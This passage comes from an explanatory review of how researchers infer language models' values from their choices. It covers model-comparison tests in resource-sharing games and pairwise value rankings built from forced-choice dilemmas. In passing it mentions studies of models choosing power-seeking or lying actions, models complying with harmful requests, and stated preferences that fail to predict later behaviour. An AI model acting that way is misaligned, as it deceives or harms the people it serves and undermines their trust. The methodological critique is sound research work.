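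Other scenarios do separate the motives, because Abels and colleagues varied the stock, the regrowth and the partner's behaviour. The study doesn't report a recovery test, which would show whether these scenarios separate the motives well enough. If the method also estimated a weight of 0.42 for simulated players whose true environmental weight was 1, the method would be at fault, but if its estimate was near 1, the models' behaviour would need explaining.

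### Fitting only one part of the model

Abels and colleagues also asked whether the inferred preferences and the behavioural parameters each improved predictions. They fitted the full model to three quarters of the scenarios, predicted choices in the rest, and compared the results with four simpler models:

| Preferences | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| As instructed | Optimal |
| As instructed | Optimal planning, with fitted precision |
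| As instructed | All five parameters fitted |
| Fitted | Optimal |

The full model generally predicted better than all four. The most informative comparison is with the model that kept the instructed preferences and fitted all five behavioural parameters. The full model predicted significantly better than this one on every measure in every game, though the gap was smaller than with the model of a player who pursued the instructed preferences optimally. So limited planning, lapses and the other departures from optimal play don't fully explain why the language models acted differently from their instructions.

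It doesn't follow that they had different priorities. The inferred preferences can reflect any systematic error that the five parameters leave out. For example, if a language model misunderstood how the stock regrows, it might extract too much every time, and the analysis could fit this by lowering the model's environmental weight. The lower weight would improve predictions in new scenarios because the misunderstanding would recur in them. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

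The comparison with the model that fits preferences but assumes optimal behaviour is less useful, because a model that allows almost no slips is easy to beat. A fairer comparison would use a model that fits both preferences and precision, which is ordinary noisy optimality, but none of the four comparisons includes one. The results therefore support allowing for error, but they don't show that the parameters for planning, repetition and lapses improve on random noise alone.

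Abels and colleagues also checked predictions in a changed environment by using the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting them. They compared these predictions with those of a player who pursued the instructed preferences optimally. The transferred model usually predicted the actual choice at least as often as the optimal player did, and it always gave the observed choices a higher probability. Parameters from the collective-risk game transferred best.

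Successful prediction in a new game is better evidence than prediction within one game, because the same action has different consequences in each game. But the transfer carried over both the preferences and the behavioural parameters, so some of its success may come from knowing how erratic each language model is. Transferring only the preferences and refitting the behavioural parameters in the new game would show how much the preferences contribute. Each game and each set of instructions also had only one wording, so the results might change if the same choices were described differently.

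### Ranking values from forced choices

Other studies rank values by how often a language model chooses each one when they conflict. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas about risks such as power-seeking, in which each action serves some values at the expense of others. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to write scenarios in which two values from a chosen list conflict.

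A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is to give each value a score s and assume that

P(value A wins over value B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the agent favours privacy over truthfulness in 75% of their conflicts, privacy's score is higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. The analyst fits the scores to all the pairs at once. This is noisy optimality again, with the values as the options. Unlike Abels and colleagues' model, it has no separate parameters for other kinds of error.

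Suppose a language model has this 75% preference for privacy, but in 40% of questions it picks whichever option comes first. Privacy then wins 85% of the time when it is listed first and 45% of the time when it is listed second, so an analyst would rank privacy lower if it were always listed second. If the analyst randomises the order, privacy wins 65% of the time. The ranking is then correct, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.1 to 0.6. Abels and colleagues cite studies in which language models' choices varied with the order of the options, and others in which models' stated preferences did not reliably predict what they later did.

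A test's format can favour one kind of value, and randomising the order doesn't correct for this. Liu and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended conversations, in which a language model played the user and the model under test answered in its own words. In the conversations, models gave less support to protective values, such as avoiding harm, and more to personal ones, such as the user's autonomy. Open-ended replies are closer to what users would get, whereas a multiple-choice question is more like asking a model what it thinks it should do. The open-ended ranking is therefore a better guide to how an assistant will treat its users, though it also depends on the kinds of conversation in the test.

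Instructions also affected these rankings. When Liu and colleagues put a detailed order of values in the models' instructions, agreement with that order improved by 14%. Chiu and colleagues found that the values they inferred helped to predict risky behaviour, both in their own dilemmas and in a separate collection of harmful requests, so the rankings are useful as a warning. But a model that tends to go along with any suggestion in a prompt could produce the same pattern without ranking any value above another, because it would both choose the risky action in a dilemma and comply with the harmful request.
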